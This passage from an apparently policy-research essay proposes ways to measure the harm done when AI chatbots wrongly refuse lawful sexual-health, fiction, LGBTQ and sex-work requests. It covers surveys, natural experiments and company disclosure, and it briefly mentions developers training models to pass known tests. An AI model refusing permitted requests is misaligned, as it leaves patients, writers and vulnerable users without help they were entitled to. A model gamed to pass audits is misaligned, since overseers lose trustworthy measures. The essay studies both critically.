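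Running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost about $11,000 to $14,000, and repeating every query 100 times could raise that to more than $1 million. A version for sexual topics would be much cheaper because it wouldn't need to copy out whole encyclopedia pages. A thousand short questions with answers of a few hundred words would use roughly a sixtieth as much text, so researchers could ask each one dozens of times for the price of one AI Watchman run. The set could include questions about painful sex and requests for help with court statements, love scenes and screening clients. Researchers would need to test consumer apps as well as developer interfaces, since the apps tend to refuse more.

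### From refusals to harm

A refusal rate treats a novelist who rewords her request as equal to a patient who gives up. To estimate harm, researchers would have to find out what each person needed, whether they got it somewhere else, and what the delay or the search cost them. In simplified form,

*harm per false refusal* = *chance of going without* × *value of the help* + *cost of delay* + *cost of exposure*.

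Exposure means having to reveal something to get help elsewhere. A teenager who can't ask a chatbot about being gay may ask a parent who reacts badly. A sex worker may have to describe her work to someone who could report her. Exposure and delay probably do the novelist little harm, and most of the harm to her is the lost help with her book.

Rule A refuses 158,400 extra lawful requests. If 90% of the people behind them reword the request and get an answer, 8% find help elsewhere, and 2% go without, then 3,168 people get no help, or about 16 for each extra case of abuse that rule A stops. That is much easier to accept than a ratio of 792, provided that few of the 16 needed something important. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

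The same adjustment applies to the abuse that rule A stops. If half of the 200 people it turns away go straight to a nudification site, the rule prevents 100 cases, not 200. A study that followed up refused patients but assumed every refused abuser gave up would be biased in favour of refusing.

Counting refused requests can also give a different result from counting the people affected. If one person asks for nearly the same erotic story a thousand times, as some WildChat users did, a filter that blocks it adds a thousand refusals but frustrates one person. Researchers should report both how many requests a filter blocks and how many users it blocks at least once.

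### Studies of refused users

The simplest study would be a survey of users. After a refusal, a chatbot could ask the user what they wanted and, a week later, whether they had found it. Many would not answer, particularly those with the most to hide, so the replies would give a minimum for the harm, not an average.

Surveys could reach people who have stopped using chatbots. Sex workers, survivors, LGBTQ groups, patients and writers should help design the surveys, because they know which losses matter and which questions might put someone at risk. Sex workers, for example, would know that a refusal to explain how to check a client's references matters more than a refusal to polish an advertisement. The surveys on FOSTA relied entirely on advocacy groups to recruit respondents. New surveys could also recruit through clinics and general survey panels.

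No one had surveyed a comparable group before FOSTA, so later researchers had to rely on people's memories. Researchers who want to study the next change in a chatbot's rules should run their first survey now and ask about events within a fixed period, such as the past three months.

A survey should also cover sexual content that people didn't want. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that Character.AI's users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. But one user posted a warning after a chatbot described coercive sex. Neither error rate would include that case, because the user hadn't made an abusive request and the chatbot hadn't refused anything.

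When a developer changes its rules, researchers can compare heavy and light users of the affected content, much as economists compared cities that had relied more or less on Backpage. Suppose a company bans explicit fiction, and people who had written a lot of it then use the service 30% less, while people who had written none use it 5% less. The ban would probably explain most of the 25-point difference. Researchers should define heavy users by several months of earlier activity, because people chosen for one unusually busy week would probably write less the next week even without a ban.

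Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 would have allowed an even better comparison. The company later restored the feature only to people who had joined before February. People who joined in the last days of January were presumably similar to those who joined in the first days of February, so Replika could have compared how long each group stayed and how they felt. No such study seems to have appeared.

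OpenAI's age prediction allows a similar comparison. Adults whose scores fall just on either side of the cut-off probably differ very little, yet only one group gets the restricted version of ChatGPT. OpenAI could give both groups the same survey about unanswered questions and the use of other services. The survey would have to include people who have since proved their age, or it would miss the adults whom the restrictions bothered most.

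Usage data from other services could show where people go when a model refuses them. On OpenRouter, the share of role-play text handled by models with private weights fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% late that year, according to *State of AI*. *State of AI* suggests that lighter filters are part of the appeal of open-weight models. But those models were also improving and often cost less, so the shift is weak evidence that refusals drove people away. A jump in the use of other models within days of one developer tightening its rules would be much stronger evidence.

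### What companies would have to publish

Outside researchers can send test prompts, but only companies can see what real users ask and how often the model refuses. OpenAI has largely answered the privacy objection to publishing such data. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, gives figures on what people used ChatGPT for up to September 2026. Software classifies 100,000 messages a month from adults' accounts without any researcher reading them. OpenAI then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can learn much about a particular message.

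OpenAI could add two labels to this system, one for the kind of sexual request and one for whether ChatGPT answered, cut or refused it. If 1% of the sample were lawful sexual requests, the sample would include about 1,000 of them a month. If the true refusal rate were 4%, the 95% interval would run from about 2.8% to 5.2%, before allowing for the noise and the classifier's mistakes. That is precise enough to distinguish rules like A and B. Breaking the figures down by language or type of request would take a larger sample or several months of data.

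Anthropic has come close to publishing refusals by category. In a 2025 study, it reported that Claude resisted a user's request or statement in fewer than 10% of conversations about advice, counselling and companionship. But the figure combines refusals with replies that only challenged the user, for example by questioning negative self-talk. Anthropic also left sexual and romantic role-play out of that part of the study because there was so little of it.

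Companies should also publish how many users appeal refusals, how many appeals succeed and how long they take. Most would first have to give users a way to appeal. A high reversal rate would suggest that many refusals are mistaken, but a low number of appeals would not show that mistakes are rare, because a patient embarrassed by a refusal is unlikely to ask a stranger to review it.

A random sample of refusals would therefore be more informative than appeals. Each month, human reviewers could read a few hundred refused conversations that users had agreed to share, and publish the percentage that the system should have answered. Anthropic checked its classifier using conversations that users had chosen to share. People who agree to share may ask tamer questions than people who don't, so the reviewers would probably miss some of the most sensitive cases.

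Companies should run the same tests on every new model and publish the results by category. An independent auditor should keep some of the prompts secret, or developers may train their models to pass. Each company should also publish a dated list of changes to its rules, filters and models. With such a list, the researchers who saw refusals about abortion jump in September 2025 could have checked whether OpenAI had changed a rule that week.
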